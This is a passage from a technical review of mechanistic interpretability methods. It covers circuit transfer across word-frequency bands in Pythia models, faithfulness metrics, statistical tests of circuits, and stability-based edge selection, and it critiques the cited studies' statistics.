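In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on the two higher ones, but circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on the lower ones. The lower-band circuits may be more complete versions of the same circuit rather than specialised ones, since they had more edges and did slightly better on common words than the circuits found on common words, which averaged 90.7%.

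### What the shared edges do

Bayat Makou and colleagues also examined the edges shared by circuits from different conditions. By themselves, the edges found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest.

In every model above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the five-condition core and the full circuit. The circuits thus needed almost no edges specific to one band. The shared edges also included most of the known copying mechanism, in which one set of attention heads records which word preceded each word, and another uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

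A second analysis measured how much the edges specific to a band improve accuracy when added to the five-condition core. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. The lowest share transferred was 81%, in Pythia-70M.

This result is less convincing than it looks. In every model, the increase equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, but in the study's own breakdown, edges found in only one condition account for almost none of that gap. The analysis seems to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, many of which are also in other bands' circuits, so high transfer would be unsurprising. The test of edges shared by three or more conditions does not have this problem.

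Edges found in only one condition were also unstable. About nine in ten appeared in only one of the three draws, and EAP-IG usually ranked them beyond the cut-off for a circuit of the same size. Edges found in all five conditions usually ranked well inside it. This fits the earlier account, in which small changes in the data determine whether edges near the cut-off are selected.

### Selected edges and all outgoing edges

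How a circuit is evaluated can hide such differences. If ACDC selects one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge, while source-level evaluation also restores the other 199.

The five-condition core's accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% at the edge level and from 51% to 99% at the source level. The gap between the two levels was 22 points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, the largest model. In that model, the core barely worked by itself but looked nearly complete once its components had all their outgoing edges back.

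Source-level evaluation can make two different circuits seem equally good because it gives both connections that neither contains. However, the 85-point gap comes from an incomplete core, so it does not measure how much the method inflates the scores of published circuits.

### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the models without using the discovered circuits. They took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band, inserted it into a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target word.

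In models above 70M, it did so at least 94% of the time. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, to within 0.4 points. The team takes this as causal evidence that the bands use interchangeable representations.

These swaps worked best in a late layer in every model, and in Pythia-410M the best layer was the last of 24. By then the stream at the last position must contain the answer, because the model is about to convert it into logits. A swap would therefore succeed even if the model used entirely different computations to find rare and common words. The experiment shows that the answer has the same form across bands, but it shows much less about how the model reached that answer. Swaps in the first layers don't show this either, because they never transferred the target.

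### A control with two known mechanisms

A failure to find specialisation means little if the method could not have found any. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task in which they knew the model used two mechanisms.

1. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue words. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt's earlier words and answer from a memorised table.
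2. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the table, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse.
3. They ran the same discovery and transfer tests on those six models.

Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between draws. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, and their average transfer efficiency was −6%.

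The method can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that use clearly different components. Copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks, which is about as sharp a separation as a transformer allows. The control does not show that the method would distinguish mechanisms that share most of their components, as two mechanisms in a pretrained model might.

### The smallest detectable advantage

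The statistical power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the average advantage that n paired comparisons can detect with 80% power is roughly

(1.645 + 0.842) × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Each model gave 15 comparisons (five conditions and three draws), and s was between 1.9 and 3.9 points of accuracy. The formula gives 1.2 to 2.5 points, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report slightly higher figures of 1.3 to 2.6. The true limits are probably higher still, because comparisons within a draw share circuits and are not independent. With s at 3.9 points, detecting an advantage of half a point would take about 376 independent comparisons.

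In the test, circuits did better on their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. This is the small advantage mentioned earlier, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found only with resampled activations and attribute to the resampling.

A small degree of real specialisation remains possible, even though the result stops being significant. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger but more variable than under resampling. Zero ablation can't settle whether the specialisation is real, because the larger models barely worked under it.

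### The same test on subject-verb agreement

The team then extracted another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement. After "The curtains near the scaffold", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" despite the singular noun "scaffold". The main comparison used three frequency bands with matched word lengths.

Circuits again transferred well between bands, at 94–99%. They did 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band than on others. Only the largest gap, in Pythia-410M, remained significant after correction for testing five models. In every model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

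The replication supports the finding that circuits transfer between bands but adds less support for phantom specialisation. Circuits from different bands were about as similar as circuits from the same band, so there was little apparent specialisation to explain. Low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, and the direction of the uneven transfer reversed in four of the five models. The team did not repeat the activation swaps or the source-level comparison on this task.

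### Telling specialisation from an artefact

If two groups of prompts really use different mechanisms, their circuits should differ more than circuits from repeated runs on one group do. The edges specific to a group should recur across those runs and help on that group's prompts more than on the other's. The copying circuits clearly met only the first of these conditions. When the two circuits work equally well on their own prompts, each should also fail on the other group's prompts, as happened for a few of the variant pairs that Rai and colleagues tested.

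A circuit can transfer successfully even if the model specialises at a finer level than the circuit describes. ACDC keeps or drops an edge at all positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions. In the copying task, attribution scores at individual positions did differ slightly between bands. A shared head can also carry different signals, as one of GPT-2 small's name movers does for the two name orders in IOI.

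Accuracy can also hide differences in processing. The models' predictions settled 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common ones. This delay occurred in both the full models and the circuits, and its cause is unknown.

A circuit can also transfer because it is large enough to contain both mechanisms, as some circuits from mixed datasets did. Comparing circuits of several sizes would help detect this. When Bayat Makou and colleagues made this comparison with EAP-IG, a circuit's advantage on its own condition never exceeded 4.6 points. But at the size of the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits for the four larger models recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, so the comparison is informative mainly for larger circuits.

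A small circuit can transfer perfectly to new prompts without being the one the model normally uses on them. The transfer test corrupts every other route, so it shows only that this route is sufficient. For example, a model could use circuit A for rare words and circuit B for common ones, even though either would work for both. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish whether the models contain several independent routes, and that testing this would require removing several circuits.

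One such test would run the full model three times: without the edges found only in A, without those found only in B, and without either set. The table gives the expected results for three simple cases.

| Edges removed | A for rare words, B for common words | Either circuit suffices for all words | Neither set of edges is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | Rare words fail | No loss | No loss |
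| Only in B | Common words fail | No loss | No loss |
| Both sets | Both fail | Both fail | No loss |

If the model uses A for rare words but can switch to B when A is missing, the results will look like those in the middle column. Researchers would then also have to measure whether B's contribution on rare words increases after they remove A.

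## Measuring how well a circuit works on individual inputs

Transfer tests score a circuit by its average performance over many prompts. That average can look good even if the circuit fails on some prompts, and one kind of average can look terrible because of a single prompt on which the full model barely responds.

### Two ways to average

For a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, the full model's effect is the change in its metric when the input changes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The circuit's effect is the same change, measured with everything outside the circuit held at its values from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness on that pair is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's. The table gives invented figures for two prompts.

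| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −5.00 | 0.6 |

The mean of the two ratios is −2.05, which suggests that the circuit works against the behaviour. If we add the effects before dividing, we get 3.1/4.1, or 0.76, which suggests a fairly good circuit. The usual faithfulness formula gives 0.76 because it averages the metric over prompts before dividing.

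The two figures differ because they weight the prompts differently. Write Q_G for the full model's effect on a prompt and Q_C for the circuit's. Then

Σ Q_C / Σ Q_G = Σ w · (Q_C / Q_G), with w = Q_G / Σ Q_G

The ratio of the sums is therefore an average of the per-prompt ratios, weighted by the full model's effect on each prompt. Prompt 2 has a weight of 2.4% in this average and 50% in the mean of the ratios. If the full model's effect on prompt 2 were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the mean of the ratios would fall to −4.55, while the ratio of the sums would hardly change.

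But the ratio of the sums can hide serious failures. Suppose the full model has an effect of 4.0 on each of ten prompts, and the circuit has an effect of 4.4 on nine of them and 0.4 on the tenth. Both totals are 40, so faithfulness is a perfect 1, although the circuit recovers only a tenth of the behaviour on one prompt.

### Early evidence of unreliable scores

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined how far faithfulness depends on the way researchers test a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that a researcher has to make:

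- which units to use, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to replace a unit's entire output, one edge, or a whole path from input to output
- which replacement value to use
- whether to intervene at all token positions or only some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Like source-level evaluation, that test leaves intact some connections that are not in the circuit.

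The direction of the test matters too. If a researcher restores clean activations inside the circuit during a corrupted run, the clean signal can leave the circuit and travel along other edges. Corrupting everything outside the circuit during a clean run prevents this. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researcher's method, because the choice of ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform. They also noticed that a circuit with good average faithfulness can score very differently on individual prompts.

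The same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits do worst. They compared the circuit's output with the full model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σₜ M(t) log( M(t) / C(t) )

where M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely, and it is large when the circuit gives a low probability to tokens the model considers likely. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones for each task, which gave a million pairs.

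| Circuit | Mean divergence | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the mean is high for IOI. If the full model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5.15 (in natural logarithms) would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of about 0.6%. However, the circuit was designed for an easier test, in which the pairs differed only in their names. These pairs could also differ in the place and the object. KL divergence also compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so a circuit can have a high divergence even if it reliably prefers the right name to the wrong one.

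Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate components outside the circuit. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the corrupted prompt was the same piece of code with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the clean prompt.

The worst greater-than cases were more predictable. The clean prompt had a late start year, such as one ending in 94, and the corrupted prompt had a start year ending in 01. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the permitted endings, 94 leaves five endings and 01 leaves 98. A circuit that responded only to the corrupted prompt would have a divergence of log(98/5), or about 3.0. If the clean start year ended in 50, the same mistake would give a divergence of about 0.7. In all ten of the worst cases,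 the circuit and the model still agreed on the most likely ending.

Claims about rare failures also require many prompts. The probability that n independent prompts all fall below the 95th percentile of divergence is 0.95ⁿ, which is just under 5% when n is 59. The largest divergence among 59 prompts is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 299 prompts for the 99th percentile and almost 3,000 for the 99.9th. These bounds can be very loose. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it takes 1,282 prompts to use the sample's 96th percentile as a tighter bound on the 95th. Because their million pairs reuse the same prompts, they count the pairs as only about 1,000 independent samples.

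### Prompts on which the model barely responds

Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme per-prompt scores are weak evidence of a circuit's quality. They measure unfaithfulness, U = |1 − Q_C/Q_G|, which is 0 for a perfect circuit and 6 for prompt 2 in the example above. On one subject-verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over other prompts could not have caused a poor fit. Most circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20.

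The worst (highest) scores tended to occur on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. The raw gap |Q_C − Q_G| tended to grow with the model's effect, so the circuit's output on the worst-scoring prompts was not unusually far from the model's.

A small denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that edges' contributions also change unevenly between prompts, a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. When the model's effect is larger, most of the increase comes from the highest-ranked edges, while the many low-ranked edges contribute about the same amount. A circuit made of the highest-ranked edges therefore accounts for a smaller share of a weak effect. If every edge's contribution shrank by the same proportion, a circuit that recovered 90% of a large effect would also recover 90% of a small one.

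The two invented prompts show how this can happen. If contributions add up, the edges outside the circuit contribute similar amounts, 0.4 on prompt 1 and 0.6 on prompt 2. But the circuit's contribution falls from 3.6 to −0.5, so the excluded edges' contribution equals a tenth of the total effect on prompt 1 and six times the total effect on prompt 2.

Single-prompt scores can also get worse as the circuit grows. On the prompt with a score of about 20, a circuit of just 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but some larger circuits had scores of around 80. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit may match the model on one prompt by coincidence, even if it computes something quite different. They therefore define a pessimistic score, the worst unfaithfulness at a given size or any larger one:

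Ū(m) = max U(k), for all sizes k from m up to the full model

If U is 0.3 at 30 edges, 5 at 100 and 0.2 at 1,000, and these are the only sizes tested, the pessimistic scores are 5, 5 and 0.2. The pessimistic score never rises as the circuit grows, so a lucky match at 30 edges does not lower the 30-edge circuit's score.

The same patterns appeared on most templates of the three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The exception was Greater-than, where the raw gap first rose with the model's effect and then fell. Wu and colleagues dropped the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects before computing this correlation. That makes the correlation less convincing, though their main claim concerns prompts with small effects, which they kept.

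They recommend the ratio of the sums for a whole dataset. Discovery methods usually average edge scores over prompts, which is equivalent to scoring the model's summed behaviour, so this ratio evaluates the same behaviour the method used to choose edges. It also gives less weight to prompts on which the model barely responds.

Near-zero effects cannot explain failures on prompts where the model has a clear effect, such as the tenth prompt in the earlier example. They also cannot explain the high KL divergences for IOI and docstring, because KL divergence does not divide by the model's effect. A gap can matter even when the model's effect is modest. When a circuit from one prompt reversed the model's choice on another, the full model had a probability difference of 0.12 on the second prompt. That prompt's own circuit had a difference of 0.07, but the circuit from the other prompt had −0.22,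 so it preferred the wrong verb form. Researchers could show such failures by reporting the raw gaps for each template alongside the ratio of the sums.

### Five hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues propose five tests that provide such comparisons in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test has a null hypothesis and a test statistic. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and they reject the null hypothesis when this is below 5%.

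They tested two artificial circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The artificial ones came from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so they knew the correct circuit. The four from trained models were IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction. An induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring and induction circuits came from small transformers without MLP blocks.

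Both Tracr circuits passed the three strictest tests (equivalence, independence and minimality). The table gives the results for the other four.

| Test | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit outscores the model) | Fails (0.03) | Fails (0.24) | Fails (0.07) | Fails (0.10) |
| Independence (p-value) | Passes (0.669) | Fails (0.01) | Fails (0.000) | Fails (0.01) |
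| Minimality | Passes | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Sufficiency (size of random circuits it beats) | 30% of the model | 90% of the model | 90% of the model | 30% of the model |
| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Partial necessity, against edges from the whole model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of all prompts. The test statistic is how far the share in the sample is from 50%. All four circuits failed because they usually scored below the model. The test compares scores on each prompt but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that recovered 190% of the behaviour on half of the prompts and 10% on the rest would pass.

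A circuit can also pass because there are too few prompts to reject the null hypothesis. If it outscores the model on 20% of prompts, the p-value is 0.18 with 10 prompts but far below 0.05 with 100.

For the independence test, Shi and colleagues disable the circuit and run the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the remaining model's scores are independent of the full model's scores. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect both linear and nonlinear dependence. They shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a higher statistic than the real data.

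Of the four circuits, only induction passed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the other three leave out some information relevant to the task. But the dependence could have another cause, such as common names making a prompt easier for both versions of the model. Induction's pass is also weak evidence, because its dataset had only 40 text sequences and the team did not measure how often the test misses real dependence.

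The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues remove one edge from the circuit and measure the average absolute change in score. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges, and measure the change again, repeating this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's edge has a larger effect than removing a random edge more than 90% of the time. The test statistic is the share of random edges whose removal has a smaller effect than removing the circuit's edge. The circuit fails if they reject the null for even one edge after correcting for the number of edges tested.

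Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or about a fifth of IOI's, did not change faithfulness much. The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of that circuit's edges could be distinguished from the random ones. Like other tests that remove one edge at a time, this test would label two interchangeable edges as unnecessary.

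In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. The test statistic is the share of 100 random circuits that the circuit beats, and the circuit must beat at least 96 to pass. The team built the random circuits from random paths between input and output and varied their size. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size can still lack an essential edge, so the result shows only that these two circuits are much better than chance.

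The partial necessity test checks whether disabling the circuit does more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size. The null hypothesis is that it does more damage at most 90% of the time, and the statistic is again the share of 100 comparisons in which it does. All four circuits passed when the random circuits' edges came from outside the circuit being tested, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

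The team also found that, when they used activations from corrupted prompts, disabling the entire model did less harm than disabling only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. A fully corrupted model gives its normal output for the corrupted prompt, whereas a partly corrupted one combines signals from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from disabling a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

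### Testing a circuit and testing a procedure

All five tests treat the circuit as fixed. Their p-values account for variation in the prompts or the random circuits, but not in the data used to find the circuit. The noise floors for transfer also left out this variation. A discovery method could return a different circuit for every dataset, and each circuit could pass. To test the method, a researcher would need to repeat discovery on independent datasets, test every resulting circuit, and report how often the circuits pass and how much they differ.

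Testing also requires different prompts from those used for discovery. Suppose a search compares 1,000 circuits that all have a true faithfulness of 0.70, and each measured score has an independent sampling error of 0.05. The best score will be about 0.86 by luck, but the same circuit will score about 0.70 on average on new prompts. Real candidate circuits share edges and prompts, so their errors are correlated. This usually makes the inflation smaller, but the best score is still biased upward.

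A p-value cannot correct for choosing a circuit by its performance on the test prompts, because the tests assume that the researcher chose the circuit without looking at the test data. Comparing the circuit with random ones does not help either, since the random circuits were not chosen this way. Shi and colleagues used the original experimental setups, including the dataset supplied with the induction circuit, so their tests may favour some of the published circuits.

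To support a claim that a circuit works on new templates, researchers have to hold out whole templates, because a random split of the prompts usually puts the same templates in both halves. If they use the test prompts to choose the circuit's size, they need a third set of prompts for the final score.

### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task for discovery and 200 others for testing. They asked whether the same units matter from prompt to prompt (consistency) and whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others (specificity). They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

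1. They scored every unit on each discovery prompt and kept the top 10%, which gave one circuit per prompt. The units were either components (heads and MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons.
2. They combined the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits into a task circuit.
3. They measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit.
4. They set the task circuit's activations to zero and measured the fall in accuracy on the test prompts for its own task and for the other five.

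A task's specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on that task from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each other task's circuit. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the others lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

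| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were therefore consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were much more specific but far less consistent. Despite this low consistency, removing the shared neurons usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size, although removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

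The lack of specificity at the component level is partly due to which components the circuits contained. With EAP-IG, over 90% of each Gemma circuit consisted of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, so a circuit with a tenth of the components includes most of the MLP blocks, and a model without those would probably fail at any task. Too few MLP blocks remain to build a random control with the same composition, so it is hard to judge how necessary these circuits are. The main findings still held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their means instead of zeros.

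They also removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's. For most tasks, this reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where removing the components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The attribution method influenced component circuits even more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23. A component may therefore recur across prompts because of the attribution method or because it performs a general function that many tasks need, so its recurrence is weak evidence that it belongs to a task-specific mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, the one model in which Li and Subramani tried circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, these circuits were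 about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

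## Methods for separating stable structure from noise

Most methods for removing noise from a circuit repeat the discovery on varied data and look at what recurs, because there is weaker evidence that an edge belongs to a mechanism if it disappears whenever the prompts change. Recurrence alone doesn't prove that an edge belongs, however.

### Bootstrapped edge selection

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, filter edges by whether their scores keep the same sign across samples of the data, where a positive score means that the edge supports the behaviour. When they computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same data, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges on IOI changed sign between samples, ignoring edges with a mean score near zero. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions, 6.5% did.

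The filter starts from a dataset of N prompt pairs and a scoring method.

1. It draws ten datasets of N pairs from the original, with replacement.
2. It scores every edge on each dataset and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the edge's ten scores.
3. It forms the interval μ ± 1.96σ/√10.
4. It keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies on one side of a fixed threshold, and uses μ as the edge's final score.

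This leaves a shorter list of edges, and an ordinary selection rule builds the circuit from that list. Nikankin and colleagues tested the method with the two metrics of the MIB benchmark. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. The table gives their results on the validation data.

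| Task and model | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

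The filter improved CPR in all six cases, by 1% to 16%, but made CMD worse in four. CPR is higher when circuits outperform the full model, and it exceeds 1 only if some of them do. The filter therefore seems good at finding edges that reliably help, which is different from reproducing the model's behaviour. On the test data, the team combined the filter with an optimiser that searches for the highest-scoring connected set of edges, and CPR improved in four of the six cases.

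The interval in step 3 is also too narrow. The spread of scores across bootstrap datasets already estimates the standard error of the edge's mean, so dividing it by √10 understates the uncertainty by a factor of about three. If σ is 0.05, the interval should be μ ± 0.098, but the formula gives μ ± 0.031. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, the formula would give μ ± 0.003, however few prompts the researcher had. With a threshold of zero and ten runs, an edge with no average effect would pass about 55% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Leaving out the √10 would correct this.

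Even a corrected filter would only establish the sign of an edge's average effect, so an edge that helps on BABA prompts but hurts almost as much on ABBA prompts could still pass.

### Majority voting over repeated extractions

Voting combines the finished circuits instead of the scores. A researcher runs the discovery method on several datasets and keeps the edges that appear in more than half of the resulting circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with their three ACDC circuits for each frequency band. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but transfer between bands hardly changed.

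Voting exaggerates differences in how often the method selects an edge. If each run independently selects an edge with probability s, at least two of three runs select it with probability s²(3 − 2s). An edge with s = 0.9 survives the vote 97% of the time, and one with s = 0.1 survives 3% of the time. An edge with s = 0.5 still survives half the time, so a three-run vote is little help with borderline edges. More runs help, but they can take a lot of compute. The copying study's extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours.

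Majority voting assumes that every edge the circuit needs will appear in most runs, which may be false when edges are interchangeable. Suppose that any one of three edges can carry the answer and each run keeps one of them at random. In three runs, there is a 22% chance that each edge is kept exactly once, which leaves the final circuit with none of them. In 100 runs, each edge is kept about a third of the time, so almost certainly none reaches a majority. The final circuit can therefore fail even if the circuit from every run worked, so it needs its own faithfulness test.

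### Stability selection

The statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced stability selection, a more formal version of voting, in 2010. It takes a dataset and a rule that selects q of p candidates, which here are edges.

1. The researcher repeatedly draws half of the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. She applies the rule to each half-sample.
3. She keeps the edges that appear in at least a share t of the results, where t is above one half.

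The output is a set of edges and an upper bound on how many of them are there by mistake:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2t − 1)p)

With 30,000 edges, 300 selected from each half-sample and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 90,000/(0.8 × 30,000), or 3.75.

If a half-sample selects an irrelevant edge with probability q/p = 0.01 (the rate for random guessing), two halves with no prompts in common both select it with probability 0.01², or 0.0001. An edge that appears in 90% of all halves must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. An irrelevant edge does so with probability at most 0.0001/0.8, or 0.000125. With 30,000 edges, the expected number of irrelevant edges that reach the 90% threshold is therefore at most 30,000 × 0.000125, or 3.75.

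The bound is useful only for small circuits, because it grows with the square of q. If each half-sample selects 5% of GPT-2 small's edges, or about 1,625, the bound is 102 false selections. For a bound of one false selection among 30,000 edges at the same threshold, q can be at most 154.

The calculation assumes that the rule does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to select any irrelevant edge. The second assumption is doubtful for edges that share a residual stream. EAP scores for all the edges leaving a head share a factor, the change in that head's activation. If that change varies a lot between prompts, all of those edges have noisy scores and can enter the top 300 by chance more often than edges from a head whose change varies less. If 100 irrelevant edges each have a 50% chance of selection in a half-sample, the same argument allows up to 0.25/0.8 × 100, or about 31,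 false selections from these edges alone.

Shared activations also make false selections tend to occur together. An average of 3.75 false selections per study could mean three or four in every study, or none in 19 studies and 75 in the twentieth.

It is also unclear what counts as an irrelevant edge, since few edges in a transformer have an effect of exactly zero. Defining a false selection as an edge that a single half-sample would select with a probability of at most 1% avoids both problems. Each such edge passes the threshold with a probability of at most 0.01/0.8 times its selection probability. The selection probabilities of all edges add up to 300, so the expected number of false selections is again at most 3.75. This bound doesn't require irrelevant edges to be alike, but it applies to rarely selected edges, some of which may be important to the model.

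The two halves must still be independent. If both contain prompts from the same templates, an edge that matters only in those templates will pass easily. Splitting the data by template avoids this.

### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* applies a similar idea to image classifiers and GPT-2 small, but its guarantee instead limits how much a decision about an edge can change when someone edits the dataset.

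1. The procedure deletes each example independently with probability d and runs the discovery method on the rest. It does this 1,000 times.
2. It includes an edge if the method selects it with a probability above a threshold τ, excludes it if the method leaves it out with a probability above τ, and otherwise abstains.
3. It tests each decision statistically, with a correction for the number of edges, so that the chance of any mistake about these probabilities is at most 0.1%.
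4. It reports the certified circuit, which contains only the included edges, and a radius r, the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions that the guarantee covers.

The radius is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

If someone edits r examples, the random deletions remove all r of them with probability dʳ, and the discovery method then receives the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore lower an edge's selection probability by at most 1 − dʳ. If the probability starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as dʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.9 and d = 0.95, this holds for up to nine edits.

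The paper's theorem states that an included edge stays included after r edits, but the proof shows only that its selection probability stays above one half, so the majority decision does not flip. If the probability fell from 0.91 to 0.55, for example, the method would still select the edge in most runs, but the procedure would abstain and the edge would drop out of the certified circuit.

A large radius requires deleting nearly all of the data. The GPT-2 experiments used 100 prompts for discovery, and two of the three tasks used a deletion rate of 99%, which gave radii of 42 and 50 edits. At that rate, a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of random draws keep none. If the discovery method returned no edges for an empty dataset, no edge could appear in 90% of runs, so the implementation must handle those draws differently. The certified edges are mostly those that recur across circuits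 found on one or two prompts, and an edge that matters only for BABA prompts would probably not qualify.

With EAP-IG as the discovery method, the certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary ones while using 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% on IOI, 12.5% instead of 20% on a version with longer prompts, and 1% instead of 4% on greater-than. On prompts with added distractions, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% on the longer version of IOI and was about the same on the other tasks. However, the team tried nine combinations of deletion rate and threshold for each task and reported the best. Ordinary EAP-IG had no such settings to tune, so part of the advantage may come from selecting the best combination.

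The guarantee also provides little assurance about a new sample. Replacing all 100 prompts takes 100 edits, well outside the radius, and a new template could change many scores at once.

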